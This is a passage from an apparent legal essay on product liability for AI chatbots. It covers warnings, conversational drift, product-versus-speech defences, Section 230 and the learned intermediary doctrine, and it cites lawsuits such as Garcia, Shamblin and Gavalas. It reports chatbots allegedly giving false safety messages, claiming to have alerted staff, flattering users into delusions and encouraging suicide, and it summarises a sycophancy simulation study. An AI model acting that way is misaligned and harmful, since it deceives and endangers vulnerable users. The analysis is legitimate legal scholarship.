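Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) limits the duty to cases in which a reasonable seller would have given a warning. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. The people at risk must be identifiable and probably unaware of the risk, and the seller must be able to reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

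In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a judge of the federal district court in New Hampshire applied these conditions to a golf car. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell from the back of the car at a race weekend in 2006. The only warning about riding there was on a dashboard decal, which someone on the back would not see. Three years before Jenks's fall, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in such a fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron began doing so in 2008. The judge predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would accept the duty, and allowed evidence on it at trial.

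The developer of a hosted chatbot could meet the duty far more easily than Textron, because it can message nearly every user through their account. If Mara's developer learned of the danger in week six, it had about a month to warn her before message 389. But some of the legal language fits hosted models badly. New Jersey's statute, which Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* describes, covers dangers that a company discovers after the product "leaves its control", and a hosted model never leaves the developer's control. Courts that treat each update or reply as a new distribution would not need a post-sale rule, because the ordinary duty to warn would apply each time.

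Sometimes the company may know which user is in trouble. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports a suit in which a plaintiff called Doe alleges that OpenAI restored the account of a user whose delusions ChatGPT was making worse. She says OpenAI called her notice of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account. Her complaint includes a claim for failure to warn, but a notice on the user's screen probably would not have protected her, since she was not the one using ChatGPT.

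### Three warnings for Mara

If the app's terms of use had accurately warned about long conversations, the warning would have had the same fault as Textron's decal, because the person in danger was unlikely to look there. Few jurors would find such a warning adequate for a risk of serious injury.

The notice that Mara saw at sign-up was easier to find, but it covered all errors equally and didn't mention that the replies might get worse. A post on the Oxford Uehiro blog asks whether telling people that ChatGPT can make mistakes is enough to protect them from their tendency to treat a language model as a person. It mentions one possible remedy, borrowed from work on misinformation, but concedes that even this may fail.

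A better sign-up notice would tell Mara what to do. The Judicial Council of California's notes distinguish instructions, which help a user avoid a danger through proper use, from warnings of unavoidable risks, which help her decide whether to use the product. The advice to put medical questions in a new chat with memory off is an instruction. It is the best case for the warning view, because anyone who followed it would be much safer. But Mara would have had to remember it for ten weeks and recognise that a complaint about her pills was a medical question.

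An alert during the conversation avoids both problems. If it appeared at message 389, before the chatbot replied, Mara would read it while she could still act on it. Her lawyers could also test the wording on other people. The company could show the alert on a timer, but an alert every 50 messages would have appeared seven times before message 389, and Mara would probably have learned to dismiss it. Twerski and Henderson caution against assuming that adding warnings has almost no downside.

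A well-timed alert needs software that can recognise message 389 as a dangerous question. According to Bloomberg Law, the Raines alleged in their original complaint that OpenAI could already identify dangerous conversations, redirect users to safety resources and flag messages for human review. But a developer with such software could do more than show an alert. It could send Mara's question to a fresh copy of the model, without the previous 388 messages, and show her that answer. The most useful kind of warning therefore gives the plaintiff much of what she needs to prove that a safer design was feasible.

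### When the warning comes from the chatbot

Zane Shamblin's parents, Alicia and Kirk, allege that OpenAI did not adequately warn users about psychological dependency and that a safety message was false. According to PolitiFact, the family said that their son's conversations with ChatGPT became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o, until he and the chatbot were telling each other "I love you". In McGuireWoods's summary, the parents argue that a proper warning would have made him more sceptical, prompted him to seek help from people and prevented his death. No court has tested these claims.

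Deseret News (2025), drawing on transcripts that CNN reviewed, reports that when Shamblin wrote in July 2025 about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here". His parents allege that this message was false, that it did not connect him to anyone, and that the chatbot carried on the conversation. NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son's Suicide* (2025) reports that on the night he died, ChatGPT gave him a crisis line's number only after four and a half hours.

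He may have had reason to ignore the message by then. The Daily Citizen, published by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family, reports that he had seen it before and had asked whether the chatbot could hand the conversation over to a human. It answered that it couldn't, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy". If that was true, the message was a fixed text and was unrelated to drift. But the answer is poor evidence of how OpenAI's system worked, because a language model usually has no information about the software around it and may generate a false explanation.

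Whatever produced the message, the exchange points to a problem that printed warnings do not have. A user can ask the chatbot whether to take its warning seriously. At message 391, Mara could ask whether the alert she had just seen applied to her, and a model that had agreed with her for weeks might call it a formality. The company could display alerts outside the conversation, in words that the model cannot change, and could instruct the model never to contradict them. The first step would help, but the second depends on the model following a standing instruction late in a long conversation, when such instructions may be least reliable.

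A false safety message can also be worse than none, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. The Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the firms behind these suits, makes a similar allegation about another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, according to the Daily Citizen. When he told ChatGPT to report its own behaviour to OpenAI's safety team, it allegedly replied that it had alerted employees, which it had no means of doing.

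Such cases may fit better under negligent undertaking, the rule that someone who sets out to protect another person must do so with reasonable care. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists that theory as a separate claim, alongside design defect and failure to warn.

### A model of the informed user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a user and a sycophantic chatbot to find out how far a warning would protect the user if it were accurate, well placed and fully believed. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, without laziness or wishful thinking.

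She is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, and she starts out giving it a 50 per cent chance. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60 per cent confident of "no", she has a 60 per cent chance of saying "no".
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
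3. The chatbot reports on one of them. With probability π it replies sycophantically, giving whichever report would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the report is false. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

At first the user takes the chatbot to be impartial. Each report that favours "no" multiplies her odds on "no" by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5), so a single report moves her from 50 to 60 per cent. She is now more likely to say "no" in the next round, and a sycophantic reply will support that too. Once she has heard twelve more reports for "no" than for "yes", she is over 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer, since 1.5 to the twelfth power is about 130. The researchers call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value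 of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Such spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and when all of them were, half of the simulated users ended up certain of the falsehood. An earlier study that Chandra and colleagues cite puts the rate of sycophantic replies from leading models at roughly 50 to 70 per cent. As a control, they simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals at every rate of made-up replies, so the flattery did harm beyond what the falsehoods alone caused.

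They then tried two remedies. One was to make the chatbot truthful, so that it could choose which evidence to report but could not invent any. This reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because a chatbot that selects evidence pointing the wrong way can usually find some. The chance that at least one of two pieces of evidence points the wrong way is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent.

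The other remedy was to tell the user exactly how the chatbot chose its replies, except for the value of π, which she estimated as the conversation went on. No sign-up notice could tell a real person that much. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they still occurred significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery was so heavy that she soon noticed it and discounted what she read. Oddly, when the two remedies were combined, the truthful flatterer was more dangerous to an informed user than the lying one, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

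A plaintiff could use these results to support both a failure-to-warn claim and a design-defect claim. The large drop in spirals suggests that a warning would have helped, and the spirals that remain suggest that a warning isn't enough.

But the simulated user can respond to what she knows only by being more sceptical. She can't ask her sister, open a new chat or close the app, so the model tests general caution about flattery but not instructions like the one for Mara. The chatbot's rate of sycophancy also stays fixed, so its replies become more one-sided only because the user's opinions do. The model therefore covers this cause of drift but not any decline in the safeguards themselves.

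Real people have weaknesses that the simulated user lacks. Dohnány et al. (2026) propose that a chatbot's habits and a person's own biases can reinforce each other, deepening false beliefs and isolation. Knowing about the flattery doesn't always stop people from spiralling. Brooks believed he had made a mathematical discovery, and Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to think he was living in a false universe. Chat transcripts show that both began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. In the user studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed the flattery trusted the chatbot less, while others found the flattery acceptable or even welcome.

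### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have tended to favour a simpler message, a reminder that the chatbot isn't a person, which California requires in some cases. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, object to this in an opinion paper of February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports their view that constant reminders could worsen the distress of already isolated people. They also argue, according to WUWM (2026), that someone repeatedly told that a chatbot is artificial may confide in it more, though the law doesn't protect those confidences as it does conversations with a doctor. They accept that well-timed reminders may be useful in some contexts.

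An experiment that PsyPost describes suggests the opposite about confiding. People disclosed more to a chatbot that the researchers had introduced as human, even when they knew that it was not. Presenting a chatbot plainly as a machine might therefore make users more guarded. But the effects were modest, and an introduction at the start may work differently from a reminder weeks later, when the user has grown attached. MSUToday (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence, which matters most for harm that builds up over months.

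A reminder also has to compete with the rest of the product. *Tool or Companion?* argues that designers give chatbots a warmth and personality that exploit a basic human bias towards seeing minds in things. One line of text every few hours seems a weak way to counter that. It would not have corrected Mara's mistake either, because she knew she was typing to software. Her only mistake was assuming that it was still as careful as it had been in the first week.

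### Why a warning does not excuse the design

A developer may be liable even if its warning was adequate. Under an older rule, in comment j to section 402A, a product with a suitable warning is not defective if it is safe for anyone who follows the warning. A developer that had told Mara to put medical questions in a new chat might win outright under that rule. The Restatement (Third) replaced it with a rule, which Twerski and Henderson quote, that a company must design a risk out of its product if it reasonably can, and cannot rely on a warning that would leave much of the danger in place.

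They cite *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), in which a mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a prominent label on the tyre warning against it. The tyre exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld his damages award, because the jury had evidence that a safer design for the tyre's inner edge was available. If a mechanic can overlook a label on the tyre in front of him, a court should not expect a notice to do much for a depressed person who dismissed it ten weeks earlier.

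An obvious danger defeats a claim for failure to warn, but, as Twerski and Henderson point out, it does not defeat a design claim if a reasonable alternative design could have avoided the danger. As the public comes to understand that chatbots become more agreeable over long conversations, warning claims will weaken, while design claims will keep most of their force.

Warnings therefore still have a role, but a smaller one. A developer that has just discovered a problem must promptly warn its users while it works on a repair. No repair is likely to remove all the risk, so users may still need a warning afterward. If no reasonable design could prevent drift, a good warning might be all the law can demand. In California, however, once Mara has shown that the design caused her injury, the developer can't rely on its notice alone. It must still justify the design, including its failure to keep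 the chatbot as careful at message 390 as it was at message 20.

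## The view that chatbot output is speech or a service, not a product

Strict liability claims for a bad design or a missing warning require a product, and chatbot companies argue that they don't sell one. In their view, words hurt Mara, and courts have long refused to apply strict liability to words. A judge who agreed could dismiss those claims before any expert had tested how the developer's model came to produce message 390.

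### Ideas in a book

Defendants can rely on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a decision of the federal appeals court for the western states. Two mushroom hunters used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which of their finds were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought copies of the book from a British publisher and sold them in the United States.

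The court decided that the ideas in the book were not a product, although the paper and binding were, and a publisher might be strictly liable for a defect in them. Judges had developed strict liability for tangible things, and the court feared that people would stop sharing their thoughts if they had to pay for every error, however careful they had been. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes.

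Like Mara, the mushroom hunters had a practical question about safety, read a wrong answer and acted on it. A developer can fairly ask why it should face more liability for bad advice than Putnam did.

However, the court accepted that aeronautical charts are products, as other courts had held. A pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. The court added that software might also be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. Mara's lawyers would rely on that remark, since nobody designed the model to tell patients to stop their pills. They would also point out that Putnam hadn't written the encyclopedia. The developer can't call itself a mere distributor of message 390, because its own model generated it.

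*Winter* matters most in federal court, because California's state judges, including the one in charge of the coordinated cases against OpenAI, don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

### A new answer each time

Even if software can be a product, a company may say that it provides a service. Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. When Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, asked a judge to dismiss *Garcia*, it argued that product liability law applies neither to "a service like C.AI" nor to "intangible content and ideas" (quoted in Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

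Greenman owned a lathe like all others of its model, whereas Mara owned nothing and received a new reply each time, much as a client gets advice over the telephone. An adviser is usually liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Long conversations strengthen this argument, because message 390 depended on 389 earlier messages that no other user had exchanged.

The argument that a chatbot provides a service is weak because only the replies are unique. The developer supplies the same model to everyone, without meeting them or adapting it to their needs, and mass distribution of that kind led courts to adopt strict liability. If the model tends to give bad advice, every user is exposed to that tendency, whereas a telephone adviser's bad advice to one client isn't built into everyone else's calls.

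### Liability for words

The First Amendment restricts the government, but a court's award of damages counts as government action, so defendants can raise it in private lawsuits. Courts have used it to protect the makers of songs, films and games. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents whose son had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. Character Technologies argued that Garcia's suit should fail for the same reason.

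Free-speech advocates worry mainly that liability would suppress lawful speech that nobody has sued over. A developer can't tell which of its millions of users will come to harm after reading about antidepressants. If it must pay whenever one does, the safest course is to stop discussing the subject, even with someone who wants to read about withdrawal before seeing a doctor and could borrow a library book with the same information. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that plaintiffs could use the unpredictability of litigation to make developers remove views they dislike. It added that without First Amendment protection for the output, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

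The First Amendment protects people who want to read or listen as well as people who speak, a point that comes up in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. A reader can learn from a paragraph even if no human meant to write it. The argument that chatbot output is speech can therefore rest on users' rights, and doesn't require the program to have rights of its own.

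The argument works best against a plaintiff who objects to an idea, such as one who says a chatbot should never discuss stopping medication. Mara's narrower complaint is that the chatbot gave her good information in message 20 and failed to give it again. If she won, the developer would have to keep a friendly conversation from changing the answer to a medical question, but it wouldn't have to remove any subject from its model.

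### The motions by Google and OpenAI

Google is using the argument about unique replies in a suit over its Gemini chatbot. Joel Gavalas sued the company in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, aged 36. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the complaint alleges that Gemini claimed to be conscious and called itself Jonathan's wife after he upgraded to a newer version in August 2025. It allegedly sent him on armed "missions" near Miami's airport and then encouraged him to end his life, which he did that October. If Gemini's behaviour changed with the upgrade, the new version may explain the change better than the length of the conversation.

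Google said in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had told Gavalas's son it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, though it conceded that AI models "are not perfect". On 15 May, Google asked the federal court in San Jose to dismiss the suit, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). This argument does not answer Gavalas's allegation that his son's account set off 38 flags for sensitive queries and that Google never intervened, because that allegation concerns how Google handled its own flags rather than what Gemini said.

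OpenAI faces several suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi sued on behalf of the estate of Tiru Chabba. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). According to Rinkerman, Joshi alleges that ChatGPT inflamed the delusions of the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, and gave him information he used to plan the attack.

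In September, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not excuse the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In October, OpenAI moved to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, "much less a defective one" (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A judge can rule on such a motion at any time, so the dockets are worth checking before citing these cases.

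OpenAI's point about factual information is strong for questions that an encyclopedia could answer, such as when a campus is busy. It does not cover Joshi's other allegation, that the chatbot told a delusional man he was sane. Such an assurance is not factual information, and this allegation is closer to drift than the claim about factual answers.

Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, and the ten counts include strict liability for design and warnings. A federal judge returned the suit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). State judges may therefore decide whether ChatGPT is a product in Florida.

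### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had already considered these defences in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He spoke mostly with chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, and one of them asked him to stay faithful to it. He withdrew from his family, left his school basketball team, and died by suicide about ten months after he began using the service. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Because the defendants had asked for dismissal, Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

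Conway began her analysis of product status with section 402A, which gives examples of products, such as a car and a chair, but doesn't define the term. She agreed that courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and cited a case in which a mother had unsuccessfully blamed a video game for her son's stabbing. But she also relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man sued the ride company after one of its drivers hit him, saying that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because his claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea it conveyed.

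Some of Garcia's allegations concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and others concerned the app's design. She alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

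She was following a distinction courts had already made for social media. In 2023, *ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part* allowed some product claims about the functions of social media platforms to proceed. Chambers treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending this analysis to AI systems.

Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and provided the computing infrastructure it needed (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, 2025). Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the part into a product and this made the product defective. Mara could make either claim against a developer that had licensed its model to the company running her app.

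Conway's ruling on speech was narrower than many people on both sides have suggested. She held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it is "at this stage". The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what the two have in common.

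Conway drew on a 2024 opinion on social media by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett distinguished an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message from an AI tool that decides for itself what counts as hateful. In the second case, perhaps no human has chosen to express anything. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

Critics found Judge Conway's reasoning unconvincing. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that the characters reply to people in words, with comments, answers and questions. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis "cursory". The critics have a point, since most readers would call a chatbot's paragraph speech if they didn't know where it came from. But Conway left open whether the output is protected.

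No appeals court reviewed her decision. A defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and Rinkerman reports that the court denied the defendants permission to do so on 15 July 2025. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) had suggested that early wins like Garcia's might be "false hope" for plaintiffs, or that plaintiffs' lawyers might "extinguish the AI industry". The settlement left both predictions untested. Other judges can cite Conway's order as persuasive authority, but they don't have to follow it.

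### Which side of the line drift falls on

Conway treated Garcia's claims as claims about design because the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That can't be the whole test, since a harmful idea in a book also reaches its reader only because somebody printed it. A better test would be whether a jury could find the defect without condemning an idea.

A chatbot's failure to end a conversation can readily be treated as a matter of product design. A rule about when the software stops replying is like a cut-off switch, and a jury can assess it without approving or disapproving of any opinion. Developers may object that the software has to read a conversation to know when to stop, but checking the user's messages for signs of danger has little to do with the company's freedom to express itself. They may also object that someone in distress might want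 to continue. That is a good reason for jurors to find the design reasonable, but it doesn't show that the chatbot isn't a product.

The loss of safeguards is also a matter of design, though developers have a better objection here. A model's caution about medication is a tendency to produce some sentences instead of others, not a separate part like the guard on a saw. A developer could argue that "the safeguard failed" is another way of saying "message 390 expressed a bad idea".

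Mara's experts could respond with their experiment comparing her thread with a new chat. The defect would be that irrelevant earlier messages changed a medical answer. Jurors would still have to accept that message 390 was the dangerous answer, but the developer could hardly dispute this, because it trained its model to give the advice in message 20. The developer would also have difficulty claiming that a reply that broke its written rules was its own expression.

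Validation is the hardest of the three to classify. At message 200, the chatbot told Mara that she knew her own mind better than any doctor could. Many people believe this, and it appears in self-help books, so a court that treated the sentence itself as a defect would be penalising an opinion.

But a sycophantic chatbot differs from a self-help author because it agrees with whoever is typing instead of expressing a view of its own. Barrett suggested in her opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently in a similar case, where an algorithm automatically shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. A federal judge in California later went further and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). However, that ruling concerned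 feeds of existing content, and a court might give more protection to sentences that a model composes.

Mara should therefore challenge the training that rewarded agreement and use message 200 only as evidence of that training's effect. A judge could still reject that claim, because developers choose a warm manner deliberately and a writer's manner is part of what the writer expresses. *Garcia* doesn't settle the point, because Conway's examples of design included human mannerisms, and some of those, such as "Uhm", were only words.

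It is also unclear whether Conway's ruling covers the model or only the app around it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from lawyers for Garcia, described the core issue as whether the language model is defective, but Conway wrote about defects in the app. If the ruling covers only the app, Mara could challenge the endless thread, the memory and the missing alerts, but perhaps not the training that made the model agreeable, which is a main cause of drift.

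### Section 230

Internet companies often have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a stranger lies about you on a social network, you can usually sue the stranger but not the network.

The defence fits a chatbot poorly because it doesn't cover information that the company itself helped to create, even in part, and no third party writes the chatbot's messages. Rinkerman notes that Joshi makes this argument in the complaint before OpenAI has raised the defence, and stresses that ChatGPT reasons and communicates with users instead of passively storing what others have written.

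A chatbot usually composes new sentences instead of repeating the web pages it learned from, and Mara asked for advice but didn't write the answer. That weakens any argument by the developer that Section 230 applies because the model learned from other people's writing or because Mara wrote half the thread. The defence would fit better if the chatbot had copied a web page word for word. Character.AI could also try it when another user had created the character, though Garcia alleged that even those characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

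### Suing without a product

Even if a chatbot isn't a product, Mara can sue for negligence. People in California generally owe one another reasonable care, whether they sell products or give advice. Some of her best evidence already concerns the developer's conduct, such as its reliance on single-question tests.

Conway also allowed a negligence claim in *Garcia*. Under Florida law, a company owes a duty of care if it creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control that risk. She held that releasing Character.AI met that standard if the allegations were true. California's coordinated social media cases are a closer guide for Mara. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the strict liability claims in those cases but let negligence claims continue, and one of the cases has since reached a jury verdict. Tech Justice Law described its three new suits against OpenAI as negligence cases when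 it announced them in October.

Mara would have to prove that the developer was careless, and she could not rely on *Barker*'s rule on the burden of proof or, probably, the *Ault* rule on later safety improvements. She would avoid these disadvantages if a statute defined software as a product.

Negligence also requires a duty of care, and courts are wary of imposing a duty to prevent another person's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that a church's pastoral counsellors had no such duty to a young man they had advised. A developer would argue that a chatbot's maker owes no more than a pastor. That defence fits a chatbot that failed to summon help better than one that made matters worse, as message 390 did. In another case, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence claims by four school districts over social media's effects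 on children (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*), though those plaintiffs were institutions, not injured users.

A chatbot company could still raise the First Amendment as a defence, as Character Technologies did against every tort claim based on harmful speech, including negligence. But the First Amendment has never been a complete defence for words that cause harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The Supreme Court of California upheld a negligence verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defence. Mara could argue that the chatbot also encouraged someone to do something dangerous, and that it was addressing a particular person, whereas a song or an encyclopedia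 addresses the public at large.

People can also sue over some false statements. In July 2026, Google failed to win dismissal of a defamation suit that the activist Robby Starbuck brought over statements its AI generated, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Conway likewise let Garcia pursue a consumer-protection claim that Character.AI had deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people. A deception claim would probably do little for Mara, who knew she was typing to software and had seen a notice that it could make mistakes.

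## The learned intermediary doctrine and chatbots with no clinician in between

The maker of an ordinary product has to warn the person who uses it. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug, or of many medical devices, has to warn the doctor instead, and the doctor decides what to tell the patient. A chatbot company that could rely on the doctrine would meet its duty to warn about drift by telling a clinician, even if the user never heard about the danger.

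No clinician recommended Mara's app or read her messages, so the doctrine doesn't help the companies she would sue. But the reasons for the doctrine show what a careful intermediary can do when a product is dangerous. Companies may claim that someone else was the intermediary, such as a therapist, a school or the business that built an app on their model.

### A slow injury and a doctor who could have caught it

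The doctrine got its name from a case about harm that built up over four years. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug widely used for arthritis, every day from November 1958 to December 1962, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. According to the opinion, reprinted in Go Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish*, the first medical article on the side effect appeared in October 1959. The manufacturer, Sterling Drug, added a warning to its product cards the next year, though jurors could find that doctors seldom looked at those cards. It did not write to every doctor until January 1963, after Cornish had stopped taking the drug.

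Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people suffer. Some courts had accepted this argument for goods sold over the counter, because an allergy warning doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know she has the allergy. The federal appeals court answered that a prescription drug also passes through a doctor, "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". A doctor who knows the early symptoms can watch for them, and the court thought this would work particularly well when the injury develops slowly. It upheld an award of $80,000.

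Manufacturers now use the phrase "learned intermediary" to limit their duty to warn, but it was first used to justify imposing such a duty. The idea is older than the phrase, and FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* traces it to a 1948 New York decision.

Judge Wisdom gave the classic statement of the reasons for the doctrine in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, so the doctor chooses the treatment by making an individual judgment "bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The doctor can also pass on the warning in words the patient will understand. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), Justice Groban adds a worry from earlier California cases that patients who read technical warnings on their own might refuse a treatment they need to survive.

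Manufacturers can still be liable under the doctrine. A patient can sue a manufacturer that failed to warn the doctor, and the court in Cornish's case held that the manufacturer would be liable whatever the doctors had done. If the manufacturer warned the doctor adequately and the doctor told the patient nothing, the patient has a claim against the doctor.

### Where the reasons stop applying

In May 1970, a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. No doctor was present at the vaccination. The nurse had read Wyeth's warning on the package insert, but nurses at the clinic did not pass such warnings on. Judge Wisdom held that Wyeth could not rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, even though the vaccine was legally a prescription drug,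 because nobody had weighed its risks for Anita. Wyeth also had reason to know that clinics gave the vaccine to anyone who came. It therefore had to warn the family or make sure someone else did.

Courts have also considered cases in which a doctor prescribed the drug but had little involvement afterwards. Carole MacDonald had a stroke after taking birth control pills for about three years. The booklet that came with them mentioned blood clots in organs such as the brain, but not the word "stroke". In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), the highest court of Massachusetts held that the manufacturer had to warn women directly, because healthy women tended to choose the pill themselves and many saw the prescribing doctor only once a year. Most courts elsewhere have declined to follow this decision, but a daily pill with yearly appointments is a fair comparison for a chatbot that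 someone uses alone every day.

Courts have disagreed more sharply about advertising. Wyeth advertised Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted in the upper arm, to women on television and in magazines. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a company that advertises directly to patients can't leave all the warnings to their doctors. The Supreme Court of Texas refused to make such an exception in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). Patricia Hamilton watched the manufacturer's video about her drug during her first infusion, after her doctor had prescribed it, so the video hadn't led her to ask for the drug. The court left open how it would treat deliberately misleading advertisements.

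New Jersey has the better argument where advertising leads the patient to choose the product, because one reason for the rule is that the doctor makes that choice. Courts don't have to settle this disagreement for general chatbots, because companies sell them directly to the public and no doctor chooses them.

### Proving that the warning would have mattered

Even when the doctrine applies, a patient must prove that a proper warning to the doctor would have changed what happened. *Himes* decided how patients can prove this in California. Michelle Himes had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help. Her doctor treated her 26 times with electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. She alleges that the treatment caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that the device's manufacturer, Somatics, never told her doctor of those risks.

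Himes's doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. Somatics argued that this defeated her claim. Groban, writing for a unanimous court, disagreed because patients sometimes refuse what their doctors recommend. Himes could prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed the stronger warning on to her and that a prudent person in her position would then have declined the treatment despite his advice. Her own testimony that she would have refused wasn't enough, since anyone might say so after being hurt. The court listed considerations for the jury, including how established the treatment was, what alternatives existed and how ill the patient was. It acknowledged that few prudent people would refuse a last resort that their doctor thought necessary to save their lives.

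Boranian (2024), writing on a blog about drug and device law, welcomed the court's refusal to create exceptions to the doctrine but objected that the new test lowers the plaintiff's burden and will lead to "outright speculation". Boranian later reported that plaintiffs were already trying to stretch the test. The objection has some merit, because jurors must imagine a warning, a conversation about it and a refusal. But the test that Somatics wanted also requires guessing what would have happened, and it relies on a doctor who may be reluctant to testify that the prescription was a mistake.

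### Scott Winters and a chatbot used alone
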